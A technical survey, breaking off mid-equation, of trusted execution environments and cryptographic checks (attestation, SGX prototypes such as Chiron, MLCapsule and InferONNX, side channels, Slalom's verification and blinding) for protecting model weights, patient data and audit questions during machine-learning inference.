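# Secure Enclaves and Cryptography for Protecting Machine-Learning Models and Data During Inference, Compared with Attestable Audits

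## The parties, the threats and what an enclave does

Confidential computing protects data while a computer works on it. Disk encryption protects stored files and encrypted connections protect files in transit, but a processor normally needs unencrypted data to compute. Whoever administers a rented machine can therefore read that data from memory. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2023) defines confidential computing as protecting data by computing inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor isolates the enclave from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and outsiders can check it remotely.

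Cryptographic methods address the same problem without special hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data it cannot read. In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A zero-knowledge proof lets a user verify that a server did a computation correctly without learning anything else about the secret inputs.

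### A hospital, a secret model and a rented machine

Suppose a hospital wants help reading patient records. A company has trained a model that does this well and keeps the model's weights (the numbers training produced) secret. The company runs the model on a machine rented from a cloud operator. A regulator will approve the service only after an auditor has tested the model with secret questions, because a company that knew the questions could train the model to pass.

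The hospital, as the user, wants to hide its records from the cloud operator and the company, and to know that the answers come from the approved model. The company owns the model and wants to hide its weights from everyone else, including the auditor. The auditor wants to keep its questions from the company and the cloud operator, and to know that the score belongs to the model the hospital will use. The cloud operator has no secrets to protect, but it controls the machine. The hardware vendor, such as AMD or Intel, never handles the records, but every check described below ultimately relies on a key that the vendor vouches for.

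Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Attestable Audits* to address the regulator's problem by running the test inside an enclave. The company loads its encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads its encrypted questions. The enclave's hardware signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test. The signed result then goes into a transparency log, a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from.

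### What "protected" can mean

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) describes a system that splits a neural network between an enclave and a graphics processor, and its definitions fit the hospital's case. Here F is the model, x is a patient record, and F(x) is the model's output for that record when someone runs it faithfully.

A system has t-integrity if, whatever the server does, the user accepts an output other than F(x) with probability less than t. The user may also abort, so a server that refuses to answer does not violate integrity. Integrity does not require F to be accurate, so a server that returns F's misreading of a scan does not violate it either.

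Input privacy means that the server learns nothing about x. Formally, for any two records x and x′, no feasible computation can distinguish everything the server sees while handling x from everything it sees while handling x′.

A definition of model privacy must specify whom the model is kept private from. For privacy from the server, the test is the same with two models in place of two records. The server must be unable to tell whether it is hosting F or F′, though it may learn the approximate size. For privacy from the client, the hospital must learn no more about F than the output F(x) reveals, which can still be a good deal. Definitions of this kind do not rule out "model stealing", described in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022), in which an attacker sends a great many queries and trains a copy of the model on the answers.

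Tramèr and Boneh add a condition that is central to audits. If the model is secret, the server must first commit to one particular model, for example by publishing a hash of it, and then show that each output came from that model. Otherwise, the user cannot tell which F the server ran. A company could give the auditor a careful model and the hospital one that is cheaper to run, and each would receive a correct F(x) for a different F.

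A system can easily have one of these properties and lack the others. The table follows a comparison by Tramèr and Boneh.

| How the company serves the model | Integrity | Input privacy | Weights hidden from the server | Weights hidden from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU server | no | no | no | yes |
| SafetyNets (cryptographic proof of correct execution) | yes | no | no | no |
| Gazelle (computation on encrypted inputs) | no | yes | no | yes |
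| Whole model inside an enclave | yes | yes | yes | yes |

SafetyNets, a design from 2017, would let the hospital detect an altered answer, but the cloud operator would see every record. With Gazelle, from 2018, the operator would see only ciphertext but could run a different model without the hospital noticing. These definitions treat the company and the cloud operator as a single "server", but the two have different permissions in the hospital's case. The company may see its own weights, the cloud operator may not, and neither may see the records.

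The enclave in the last row appears to provide every protection in the table, but only while the enclave itself remains secure. Privacy in an enclave also depends on integrity more than the table suggests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical query sent over a perfectly private channel to a program that forwards it to an insurance company. The hospital therefore needs to know which program will receive its data before it sends anything.

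### How an enclave works

On an ordinary cloud machine, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical computer into many rented virtual ones) can read and write all memory, and can pause and copy a customer's virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer written at the company Confidential.ai, explains how AMD's current server chips prevent the hypervisor from reading customers' data in memory. A small separate processor on the chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and passes it to the memory controller by a route the hypervisor cannot access. The controller encrypts data as it is written to memory and decrypts it as it is read back, so a hypervisor that dumps the memory gets ciphertext.

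Encryption alone would still let the hypervisor move or replace ciphertext, for instance by restoring an older version of a page. The hardware therefore keeps a table recording which virtual machine each page belongs to and at what address, and it raises a fault when an access does not match. The hypervisor can still shut the virtual machine down, so no enclave of this kind guarantees that the service stays up.

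None of this helps a hospital on the other side of the country, because a dishonest operator could simply claim to have switched the protection on. The hospital needs evidence, and the evidence starts with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the enclave. On AMD's chips the small processor builds it up page by page as the virtual machine starts. For each page it computes

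new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, address, page type, permissions)

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Because every step takes in the digest before it, one changed byte gives a different final value, and so does loading the same pages in another order. The measurement typically covers the firmware, the operating system kernel, the initial file system and the processor's starting state.

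The measurement does not cover anything the machine loads after booting. This matters for the company's model because weights usually arrive later, in encrypted form. The measurement then identifies the program that will run the weights, but not the weights themselves. To identify the model too, the measured program has to hash the weights and have the hardware sign that hash as well, as attestable audits do.

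Remote attestation carries the measurement to the hospital:

1. The program in the enclave generates a fresh pair of keys. The private key never leaves the enclave.
2. The program requests a report from the chip's security processor and supplies 64 bytes of its own to go in it. These hold a hash of the new public key and of a random number that the hospital has just chosen, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
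3. The security processor signs the report, which contains the measurement, the firmware versions, the security settings and the 64 bytes. It derives the signing key from secrets that AMD fused into that chip during manufacture.
4. The hospital follows the chain of certificates from the signature up to AMD's root certificate. It compares the measurement with the value it expects, and checks that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough and that the 64 bytes match.
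5. Only now does the hospital encrypt its records to the enclave's public key and send them. The company makes the same check before it releases the key that decrypts its weights.

The last step turns a signed report into protection. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, includes use cases similar to both halves of this step. In one, a healthcare system refuses to send records to a machine in an unknown state. In another, a server releases a model, or the key to one, only after attestation succeeds. In the document's terms, the attester is the machine that reports on itself, the verifier appraises the report, and the relying party acts on the result. A hospital would probably leave verification to a specialist, which it would then also have to trust.

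Intel's TDX follows the same outline, but a privileged piece of firmware called the TDX Module generates the report, and the certificates lead back to Intel, according to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026). Anyone able to misuse either vendor's keys could vouch for an enclave that does not exist.

### What the hospital still has to trust

A valid report lets the hospital identify the code the machine loaded, but it doesn't show that the code can be trusted with the records, because a backdoored program also gets a genuine measurement. Somebody has to read the source code, compile it and get a hash that matches the measurement, which works only if the build is bit-for-bit reproducible. The company can publish the code that runs the model for this check and keep only the weights secret.

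In practice this link is usually missing. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 enclave deployments, most of them from a public list of open-source SGX projects and the rest from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces. For 88 of them, the developers had not published both source code and a reference measurement, so there was nothing to compare. The researchers reproduced the measurement for ten of the other 27, three of them only after the developers supplied information that was not public. The headline figure of 91 per cent "not reproducible" therefore combines the 88 deployments that could not be checked with the 17 whose measurements the researchers failed to reproduce. The difference hardly matters to a hospital, which in either case has a signed hash of code it cannot identify.

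The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For an enclave, this means the processor, its firmware and whatever runs inside the enclave. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the software inside is often not entirely the customer's, because cloud operators commonly supply the firmware that boots a confidential virtual machine.

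The vendors do not promise any protection against physical attacks. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that this is odd, because the customer distrusts the cloud company as operator of the hypervisor but trusts the same company, as owner of the building, not to wire a probe to the memory. Their primer presents the hypervisor as an adversary that the hardware shuts out. ANSSI, however, concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and advises customers worried about this to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware. The primer describes what the design is meant to do, while ANSSI judges the existing products, including their record of published attacks, so ANSSI's assessment is the better guide for a hospital deciding where to send its records.

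### Process enclaves and confidential virtual machines

A process enclave holds a single program. Intel SGX is the standard example. Schnabl and colleagues put Arm's TrustZone in the same generation, but ANSSI does not consider it because TrustZone lacks the remote attestation that a distant user needs. Developers have to split their application into a trusted part inside the enclave and an untrusted part outside that talks to the operating system. This keeps the amount of trusted code small. Many developers found the splitting too laborious and turned to frameworks that load entire applications into the enclave, which, as ANSSI observes, loses that advantage.

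A confidential virtual machine protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX work this way, and Schnabl and colleagues also put AWS Nitro Enclaves in this category. Existing software runs unchanged, but the guest operating system becomes part of the trusted computing base. Amazon is both the cloud operator and the vendor whose key signs Nitro's attestations, so a customer such as the hospital cannot rely on those attestations if it distrusts Amazon as the operator.

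The amount of protected memory limited which of these designs could hold a modern model. The SGX processors that Tramèr and Boneh used had 128 MB of protected memory, and Mo and colleagues give 16 to 64 MiB as typical for TrustZone. VGG16, a standard image classifier of the time, takes up about 550 MB. A confidential virtual machine can use nearly all of the rented machine's memory.

Allen and colleagues attribute the increase in protected memory to a change in encryption rather than to the move from programs to virtual machines. The original SGX protected its memory with an integrity tree, a hierarchy of checksums that exposes tampering. Server chips, including later versions of SGX, replaced the tree with a simpler, deterministic scheme that scales to terabytes. Under this scheme, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and attackers with physical access to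 the hardware have since exploited that regularity. The company's model now fits in protected memory, but it is less well defended against such attackers.

### Reading the evidence

Claims about these systems rest on different kinds of evidence. A security proof shows that a protocol has a property if certain assumptions hold, and most of the system's security may depend on those assumptions. Tramèr and Boneh prove integrity and input privacy for a remote client "assuming the TEE is secure", meaning that the enclave behaves like a trusted third party on the server. They explicitly do not model the security of SGX itself. An attacker who breaks SGX can therefore expose the hospital's records even though the theorem remains correct.

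Measurements on a prototype show that the design can be built, and how fast and accurately it ran with one model on one machine. These results go out of date quickly, and prototypes tend to lack parts that a real service needs. Benchmarks of commercial hardware better predict what a customer would experience, but they measure only performance, and a fast enclave can still leak information.

A single working attack shows that the protection fails against anyone with the same access to the same hardware and firmware. The type of access matters because vendors promise protection against attacks by software alone, whereas customers may only have assumed protection against attacks that need a probe on the memory bus. The absence of a published attack is much weaker evidence that the protection works. ANSSI notes that no enclave platform of this kind has been evaluated under Common Criteria, the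 international certification scheme for security products, so confidence rests on the vendors' documentation and on outside researchers looking for vulnerabilities.

Incidents in deployed services can expose problems that none of this other evidence covers, such as mistakes in how people configured and ran a system whose enclave worked as intended. They are also the least systematic evidence, because the public learns only of failures that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

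## Running a whole model inside a processor enclave

The simplest way to use an enclave is to put the entire network inside it. The weights and the patient records are encrypted everywhere outside the processor and its protected memory. The systems in this section, built between 2016 and 2026, all used Intel SGX, and nearly all were laboratory prototypes. Most of the evidence about them consists of timings from a single desktop computer.

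### One inference, step by step

The prototypes differ in their details, but with the company's model on a cloud operator's machine, one inference goes roughly like this:

1. The hospital and the company each check the enclave's attestation report.
2. Each of them agrees on a secret key with the enclave. In the design that Hunt, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Chiron*, describe, the enclave's side of this exchange travels inside hardware-signed reports, so the operator cannot pose as the enclave.
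3. The company sends its weights in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts them and "seals" them for storage on the machine's disk, which means encrypting them again under a key that the processor derives for that program on that chip. No other program can derive the same key.
4. The hospital encrypts a patient record and sends it.
5. The enclave reads the sealed weights back from disk, checks that nobody has altered them, decrypts them in protected memory and runs the network.
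6. The enclave encrypts the answer under the hospital's key and returns it.

The operator controls the disk, so although it cannot read or edit a sealed file, it can replace the file with an older version, and SGX has no built-in way to detect this. Chiron solves this problem for models by having the user attach the model's expected hash to every query. The enclave answers only if the loaded model matches. This is close to the commitment an auditor needs, but in Chiron the hash protects only a customer who already knows which model to expect.

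### Who is protected from whom

These steps assume that the hospital can inspect the code in the enclave. Chiron, a system by Hunt and colleagues, drops that assumption. It is meant for a company that trains a model on a customer's data and wants to keep its methods secret, so the customer cannot read the code that will handle the data. Chiron instead attests a sandbox called Ryoan, whose code is public. The company's secret code runs inside the sandbox, which cuts off that code's access to the network and the disk before it sees any data. The customer has to trust the sandbox and a standard machine-learning toolkit, but not the company. The customer receives answers from the model and no other information about it.

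Hunt and colleagues tested Chiron on image classifiers. The larger one had 6 million parameters and took 3,844 seconds to answer 100,000 queries, compared with 3,825 seconds without protection. This difference of half a per cent is partly an estimate, because Chiron needed a version of SGX that was not yet on sale. The researchers counted how often the program would leave the enclave, multiplied that by the time an exit took on a laptop, and added the result to the running time. This method leaves out the time needed to encrypt memory. The network was also small enough to fit easily in SGX's protected memory, since it takes up 24 MB at four bytes per parameter. The training figures are harder to use because the text reports a 16 per cent slowdown, while the accompanying table shows Chiron finishing slightly sooner than the unprotected version.

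*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) moves the enclave to the customer's own machine. The hospital would download the enclave program, inspect it and run it on its own hardware, and the company would send the encrypted weights only after attestation. Patient records would never leave the building, but the company's weights would be at risk because they would sit on a computer whose owner might want to copy them. MLCapsule hides the weights but treats the network's architecture as public.

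The paper includes a proof that a user of MLCapsule learns no more about the weights than someone querying the same model over the internet. The proof assumes that nobody can forge an attestation. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge that the Foreshadow attack had already broken the SGX generation they used, and they advise against using it in practice. A dishonest customer would also have unlimited physical access to the chip, and the vendors do not promise that the chip can withstand this. The enclave enforces billing by counting queries and stopping at the number the customer has paid for. It stores the count in a sealed file, so a customer who restores an older copy of the file could regain used queries unless a separate hardware counter prevents it.

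On a desktop PC, VGG-16 took 1,145 milliseconds per image in MLCapsule and 736 without protection. MobileNet, a much smaller classifier, took 427 milliseconds in MLCapsule and 197 without protection.

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) is designed to let a hardware maker ensure that only networks it has approved run on its devices. The maker retrains each approved network slightly so that some of its weights carry a hidden fingerprint specific to the device. While the network runs on the ordinary processor, an enclave periodically copies in the marked weights, extracts the fingerprint and compares it with a stored value. The network is stopped if even one bit differs. The design does not hide the inputs or the weights from the machine's operator.

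Checking a model slows inference much less than protecting it does. With one check per 100 images, DeepAttest added 0.7 per cent to the running time of VGG16 and 1.9 per cent to that of MobileNet, whereas running the networks entirely inside SGX made them 12.34 times slower on average. The check is fast partly because it reads only about a tenth of the weights. This also makes it weaker than a hash of the whole file, which would expose a change to one bit. With the settings that Chen and colleagues used, an attacker who alters more than 4 per cent of the weights escapes detection at most one time in ten, and smaller changes are more likely to escape. Despite its name, DeepAttest only decides locally whether the model may run, and it gives a remote auditor no signed statement.

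### Why 128 MB made large networks slow

The SGX chips in these experiments had 128 MB of protected memory, of which a program could use about 90 MB. When a program needs more, SGX encrypts some of its pages, moves them to ordinary memory and brings them back on demand. The system software that moves the pages runs outside the enclave, so the processor has to leave the enclave and return each time. The processor also clears its cache of recent address translations, which slows the next memory accesses.

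VGG16 has about 138 million parameters, or 553 MB at four bytes each. (Chen and colleagues list it at 276.7 MB, which fits two bytes each.) Taking 500 MB as a round figure, the cost of paging works out as follows:

- A page holds 4,096 bytes, so the weights fill about 122,000 pages. The usable 90 MB holds about 22,000.
- The network reads its weights in order, from the first layer to the last, and starts again at the first layer for the next image. If the system always evicts the page that has gone unused longest, the early layers are gone by the time the next image needs them. All 122,000 pages must then come back in for every image. A perfect eviction policy would save only the 22,000 that fit.
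- Hunt and colleagues measured 3.14 microseconds for a forced exit and return. 122,000 × 3.14 microseconds is about 0.38 seconds per image.

That is half the time VGG-16 takes to run unprotected on the MLCapsule machine, and it does not include encrypting the pages that leave the enclave or decrypting and checking those that return.

In one MLCapsule experiment, a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs had 64 MB of weights. The first version of the program exceeded the enclave's memory limit because it held both the weights and their 64 MB sealed copy during decryption, and the layer took one second to run. When Hanzlik and colleagues decrypted the weights in 2 MB chunks instead, the layer took 0.097 seconds. Outside the enclave, it took less than 0.005 seconds.

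Fully connected layers slow down most because they use each weight only once per image, so the program loads a weight into the enclave for a single multiplication. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights all over the image. In MLCapsule, most of the ordinary convolutional layers tested ran about 1.2 times slower than outside the enclave, and fully connected layers ran up to 25 times slower. Processing many images together also lets the program reuse each weight it loads. The Chiron queries ran in batches of 1,000, but a hospital that wants an answer about one patient cannot wait for a batch.

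Paging does not fully explain why the slowdowns reported for whole networks differ so much. Hanzlik and colleagues measured slowdowns of 1.6 times for VGG16 and 2.2 times for MobileNet on a desktop chip. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 12.34 times on a chip only one generation newer. Software probably accounts for much of the gap. Hanzlik's system, MLCapsule, used a small purpose-built library and was compared with the same library outside the enclave, while Chen's DeepAttest experiments ran SGX through a general-purpose container system. Slowdown is measured relative to the unprotected version, so a well-optimised baseline makes the same enclave look worse.

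### Loading the model in pieces

If a network does not fit in the enclave's memory, the program can load part of it, run that part, discard it and load the next. *InferONNX* (Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis, 2025) automates this for models in ONNX, a common file format that describes a network as a graph of operations. An interpreter in the enclave carries out the operations one by one, so the model file is data rather than a program. This limits what a malicious model supplier could do with a hospital's records.

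The interpreter and its supporting software take up about 59 MB, leaving roughly 41 MB for the model. InferONNX partitions the model by going through its graph from the last operation to the first, adding up the estimated memory each one needs. It starts a new partition when the next operation would push the total over the limit. Any operation that ran at least 12 times slower inside SGX in earlier profiling gets its own partition. SqueezeNet, with 4.8 MB of weights, needed three partitions, and the 451 MB EfficientNet V2 needed 77. EfficientNet V2 used around 530 MB of memory near its peak without partitioning. After partitioning, every model stayed within about 100 MB.

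The paper's headline figure, a maximum overhead of 3.65 times the unprotected run, is for EfficientNet V2 with the whole model already in memory and no partitioning. The other large models ran 2.15 to 2.38 times slower under the same conditions. Loading a whole large model from disk for each request made the enclave run another 3.84 to 6.2 times slower. Partitioning reduced this slowdown, making disk-loaded runs 1.46 to 4.04 times faster, with the largest gain for EfficientNet V2 and almost none for the two smallest models.

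These ratios imply that a partitioned EfficientNet V2 took between 3.5 and 5.6 times as long as an unprotected copy held in memory. Partitioning therefore recovers most of the time lost to loading from disk, but the partitioned model may still be slower than the headline figure suggests.

The method also cannot divide a single operation. This makes VGG16 hard to handle, because its first fully connected layer alone has 25,088 × 4,096 weights, or about 411 MB. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis leave splitting such layers to future work.

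In *Trusted Yet Flexible*, Steiakakis and Vasiliadis (2026) put a complete Python environment inside SGX, which earlier researchers had avoided because Python uses so much memory. They compared it with an enclave program written in Rust, a lower-level language, on the same machine. The table gives the seconds per image outside the enclave and then inside it.

| Network | Python, model in memory | Rust, model in memory | Python, model loaded from disk |
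|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.076 → 0.089 | 0.121 → 0.096 | 0.073 → 0.192 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.092 → 0.092 | 0.229 → 0.400 | 0.084 → 1.145 |
| Inception-V3 | 0.225 → 0.587 | 0.697 → 1.656 | 0.279 → 5.477 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.283 → 0.551 | 0.665 → 1.328 | 0.321 → 8.142 |
| EfficientNet-V2-L | 0.994 → 1.958 | 1.316 → 4.802 | 0.905 → 25.412 |

Python's size mattered little when the model was already in memory. Steiakakis and Vasiliadis explain that most of the Python environment is unused during inference, and that SGX adds overhead only for memory the program uses. They attribute the Rust version's higher overhead to how it handles memory, but they did not test that explanation separately. Oddly, the Rust version of SqueezeNet ran faster inside the enclave than outside, and MobileNetV2 showed no slowdown in Python although the paper lists it at 215 MB, well over the limit. Either the listed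 sizes are not the memory used during inference, or model size predicts the slowdown less well than the paper suggests.

The last column matters more in practice. Without partitioning, a model that starts on disk can take about 30 times as long inside the enclave, so a service would have to keep its models loaded. Using Python also means the hospital has to trust an interpreter, numerical libraries and a small operating system, which adds much more code to inspect.

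### What memory accesses reveal

Encryption hides the contents of a memory page but not which page the program accesses. Under SGX, the operating system controls the tables that map an enclave's memory, so a hostile operator can mark pages as missing and record which ones the enclave tries to access.

Suppose the hospital's model is a decision tree whose first question is whether the patient's temperature is above 38 degrees. The "yes" branch is stored on page A and the "no" branch on page B. The operator cannot read the record, but can tell from a request for page A that the patient has a fever. Each later page request can reveal another answer, until the final page reveals the diagnosis. Hunt and colleagues cite practical attacks on SGX that used the pages an enclave accessed to reconstruct words from documents as well as images.

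The remedy is a data-oblivious algorithm, which accesses memory in a pattern that does not depend on the private data. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) presents such algorithms for SGX, including versions of neural networks and decision trees. They are designed for several organisations that want to train a model on their combined data, using a machine that none of them controls. Each organisation's data has to stay hidden from the machine's operator and from the other participants.

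The basic trick is to read everything and keep only what is needed. To fetch item k from a list of n items without revealing k, the program computes

result = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where bᵢ is 1 if i = k and 0 otherwise, and it computes each bᵢ without a branch. The operator sees the same n reads whatever k is. The price is n reads in place of one. A decision tree that asks ten questions normally visits ten nodes, but a complete tree of that depth has 1,023, and an oblivious version that scans the whole tree visits them all.

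Neural networks are less affected. Their convolutional and fully connected layers already read every weight in the same order for every input, so their memory accesses reveal little about it. The exceptions are small steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero, which a programmer can write without a branch.

Obliviousness protects the hospital only if somebody can check that the code is oblivious. Chiron keeps the company's code secret, and Hunt and colleagues concede that no customer could verify that such code is oblivious. They also concede that malicious code in their sandbox could signal through timing, for example by encoding a secret in the number of training rounds. They estimate that these channels could leak dozens of bits, which is tiny compared with a training set but enough to reveal one patient's diagnosis. MLCapsule avoids the conflict between secrecy and verification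 by publishing the code and keeping only the weights secret.

Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis reduce the risk of side channels by serving one client at a time. This helps against other users of the service, but the operator still controls the page tables.

### From image classifiers to language models

None of these prototypes was timed running a language model. Steiakakis and Vasiliadis mention language processing among their workloads, but every network in their tables classifies images.

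The slowdowns measured in the desktop experiments cannot simply be scaled up to a large language model. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 GB, and an ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word) that it generates. On a chip with 128 MB of protected memory, each token would require 3.4 million page loads and nearly 11 seconds for leaving and re-entering the enclave. Current server chips can protect enough memory to hold the whole model, so nobody would run it that way today. On those chips, the paging overhead that dominates the older measurements largely disappears, leaving the time spent encrypting memory traffic and doing the computation itself. The desktop experiments did not measure these for a model of this size.

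A language model's memory use also grows with the conversation, because the model runs once per token and stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. An image classifier runs once per picture and needs the same amount of memory each time. InferONNX plans its partitions in advance from fixed estimates, and Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis already note that results carried over from one partition to the next can push a run past the memory limit.

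Language models can also leak more than image classifiers. They first look up each token of the prompt in a table, and the row they read depends on the token. If a row holds 4,096 numbers of two bytes, it fills two memory pages, so an operator watching which pages are read could recover the hospital's prompt almost word for word. An oblivious lookup would hide the row, but in a table of 50,000 rows it would read about 410 MB per token instead of 8 KB. Some language models also select a different subset of their weights for each token, which the operator could observe too, and the number of times the model runs reveals the length of the answer. The image classifiers in these experiments have none of these leaks, so a prototype that reveals little about an image may reveal a great deal about a prompt when it runs a language model.

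Nearly all the ratios above compare an enclave with an unprotected run on the same ordinary processor, but companies normally serve large language models on GPUs. A customer used to GPU speeds would therefore lose the GPU's speed and also incur the enclave's overhead. Hunt and colleagues list the lack of GPU enclaves as a limitation of Chiron, and Chen and colleagues had to simulate one because none existed. The attestable-audit prototype runs in an AWS Nitro enclave without a GPU, while Slalom aims to keep the GPU's speed by sending most of the arithmetic to a GPU outside the enclave.

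## Splitting a model between an enclave and an untrusted GPU

Most of a neural network's work is multiplying data by weights. These linear steps alternate with non-linear ones that need little computation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. When Tramèr and Boneh ran VGG16 on one processor thread, the non-linear steps took about 1.5 per cent of the computation. GPUs multiply matrices much faster than enclaves do. MobileNet processed 16 images a second inside an SGX enclave and 900 a second on a GPU. These differences are the reason for keeping the non-linear steps inside the enclave and sending the multiplications to a GPU in the same machine.

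Some recent NVIDIA GPUs can isolate their own memory, but the A100, the V100 and the consumer RTX 4090 cannot. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that data centres replace GPUs too slowly for protected ones to become common soon. The designs in this section therefore assume an unprotected GPU, which means that whoever controls the machine can read everything the GPU receives and alter everything it returns.

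### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Suppose the enclave sends matrices A and B to the GPU and gets back a matrix C, which should equal AB. Recomputing AB in the enclave would cancel the benefit of using the GPU, so Slalom, Tramèr and Boneh's system, uses a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave picks a random vector s and compares Cs with A(Bs). Computing these requires only multiplying matrices by vectors, which takes far less computation than multiplying two matrices.

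Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the operator changes the 50 to 51, and the enclave draws s = (2, 3):

- Bs = (28, 38)
- A(Bs) = (104, 236)
- Cs = (104, 239)

The second entries differ, so the enclave rejects the result. If it had drawn s = (2, 0), it would have missed the error, because the column containing the wrong number would have been multiplied by zero.

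If the enclave draws each entry of s at random from a set of |S| numbers, a wrong result passes the test with probability at most 1/|S|. This is because when C is wrong, C − AB has a non-zero entry, say in column j. Once the other entries of s are fixed, at most one value of the j-th entry can make the row containing the error multiply out to zero. Repeating the test k times with new vectors lowers the bound to 1/|S|ᵏ. A correct result always passes. The bound holds for any C the operator chooses without knowing s.

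For n × n matrices, the test takes 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. For n = 1000, that is three million multiplications compared with a billion.

Slalom reduces the enclave's computation further because a network's weights stay the same from one query to the next. For a layer with weights W, input x and output y = xW, the enclave chooses a vector s and computes Ws in advance. It then only has to check that y·s equals x·(Ws). With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the check takes 2,000 multiplications, compared with a million for the layer. The enclave also no longer needs the weights during a query, so its memory use for VGG16 falls from 550 MB to 36 MB, which fits within SGX's limit.

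The enclave can use the same s for every layer and query because s never leaves it. Reuse raises the error bound at most in proportion to the number of checks. Slalom checks each layer twice, with the entries of s drawn from −2¹⁹ to 2¹⁹, so an altered layer passes with a probability of about 1 in 2⁴⁰. For a network of 50 layers, the chance of accepting a wrong final answer, which is the t in the definition of t-integrity, is about 1 in 22 billion.

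The check requires exact equality, but computers normally round the results of arithmetic on fractions. Slalom therefore multiplies inputs and weights by 256, rounds them to whole numbers and calculates modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, so the arithmetic is exact. The rounding lowered VGG16's accuracy from 71.0 to 70.6 per cent. Slalom guarantees the output of the rounded model, so an auditor would have to test that version.

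### Hiding the input from the GPU

The check reveals an altered result, but the GPU still sees the patient's record. To hide it, Slalom uses the defining property of a linear function f:

f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

In the method Tramèr and Boneh call blinding, the enclave picks random noise r and computes u = f(r) before any record arrives. When the record x comes in, the enclave sends x + r to the GPU, gets back f(x + r), and subtracts u, which leaves f(x).

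Here is the same calculation modulo 17, with f(x) = 3x₁ + 5x₂:

1. In advance, the enclave draws r = (15, 6) and computes u = 45 + 30 = 75, which is 7 modulo 17.
2. The record is x = (4, 7). The enclave sends x + r = (19, 13), which is (2, 13) modulo 17.
3. The GPU returns 6 + 65 = 71, which is 3 modulo 17.
4. The enclave computes 3 − 7 = −4, which is 13 modulo 17. Computing f(x) directly gives 12 + 35 = 47, also 13 modulo 17.

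The GPU sees only (2, 13). For every possible record, exactly one r would have produced that pair, and each r was equally likely, so the pair reveals nothing about the record. The arithmetic has to wrap around because, with ordinary numbers, an unusually large sum would suggest a large input.

The noise must also be new each time. If the enclave used the same r for two records, anyone watching the GPU could subtract one blinded record from the other, cancelling the noise and leaving the exact difference between the two patients' records. Slalom uses each r once. Its noise comes from a cryptographic generator, so the privacy proof assumes that nobody can feasibly distinguish the generator's output from true randomness.

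Computing f(r) takes as much work as computing f(x), and the enclave has to do it for every layer of every future query. Blinding therefore moves the slow computation earlier but doesn't remove it. Tramèr and Boneh suggest blinding for services whose queries arrive irregularly but need fast answers. A hospital that sent scans around the clock would use up the prepared noise and then have to wait for the enclave. Storing f(r) for one VGG16 query also takes about 54 MB, since the model's layers produce 13.6 million output values per image at four bytes each.

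### What Slalom gained

Tramèr and Boneh ran Slalom on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-6700, which supports SGX, and an NVIDIA TITAN XP GPU. They compared it with running the whole network in the enclave on a single thread. In their main results, Slalom had 6 to 20 times the throughput of this baseline when it provided only integrity, and 4 to 11 times when it also kept the input private.

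| Network | Speedup with integrity | Speedup with integrity and input privacy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet, modified to suit Slalom | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 | 4.4 to 9.0 |

With integrity checks, standard MobileNet ran only 3.6 times faster, less than the headline range suggests, because checking a layer saves less time when the layer does little arithmetic. The privacy column leaves out the time spent preparing noise. Its ResNet figures come from a preliminary version that did the right amount of work but did not use correct noise values.

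Slalom still gave a large speedup without SGX's tight memory limit. Tramèr and Boneh repeated the test on the same processor outside SGX, and VGG16 ran 19.5 times faster with integrity checks. Slalom is still slower than an unprotected GPU, which had more than 50 times the enclave's throughput. A faster GPU would hardly have helped, because the GPU accounted for at most a tenth of Slalom's running time. The enclave spent the rest checking results and encrypting and decrypting data.

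The most important limit for the hospital's case is that the server's operator can read the weights. The GPU needs W for the multiplication, and neither the check nor the blinding hides it. The company could use Slalom on its own machines, where it would see its weights but not the patients' records. On a rented machine, the cloud operator could read the weights too. An audit on the company's own hardware fits the design better, since blinding would hide the auditor's questions and the enclave can issue a commitment to the model it used.

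Language models raise another difficulty. Blinding works when one side of each multiplication is a fixed weight matrix. In attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, both sides depend on the prompt. If the enclave blinds both, the GPU returns

(Q + R)(K + T) = QK + QT + RK + RT

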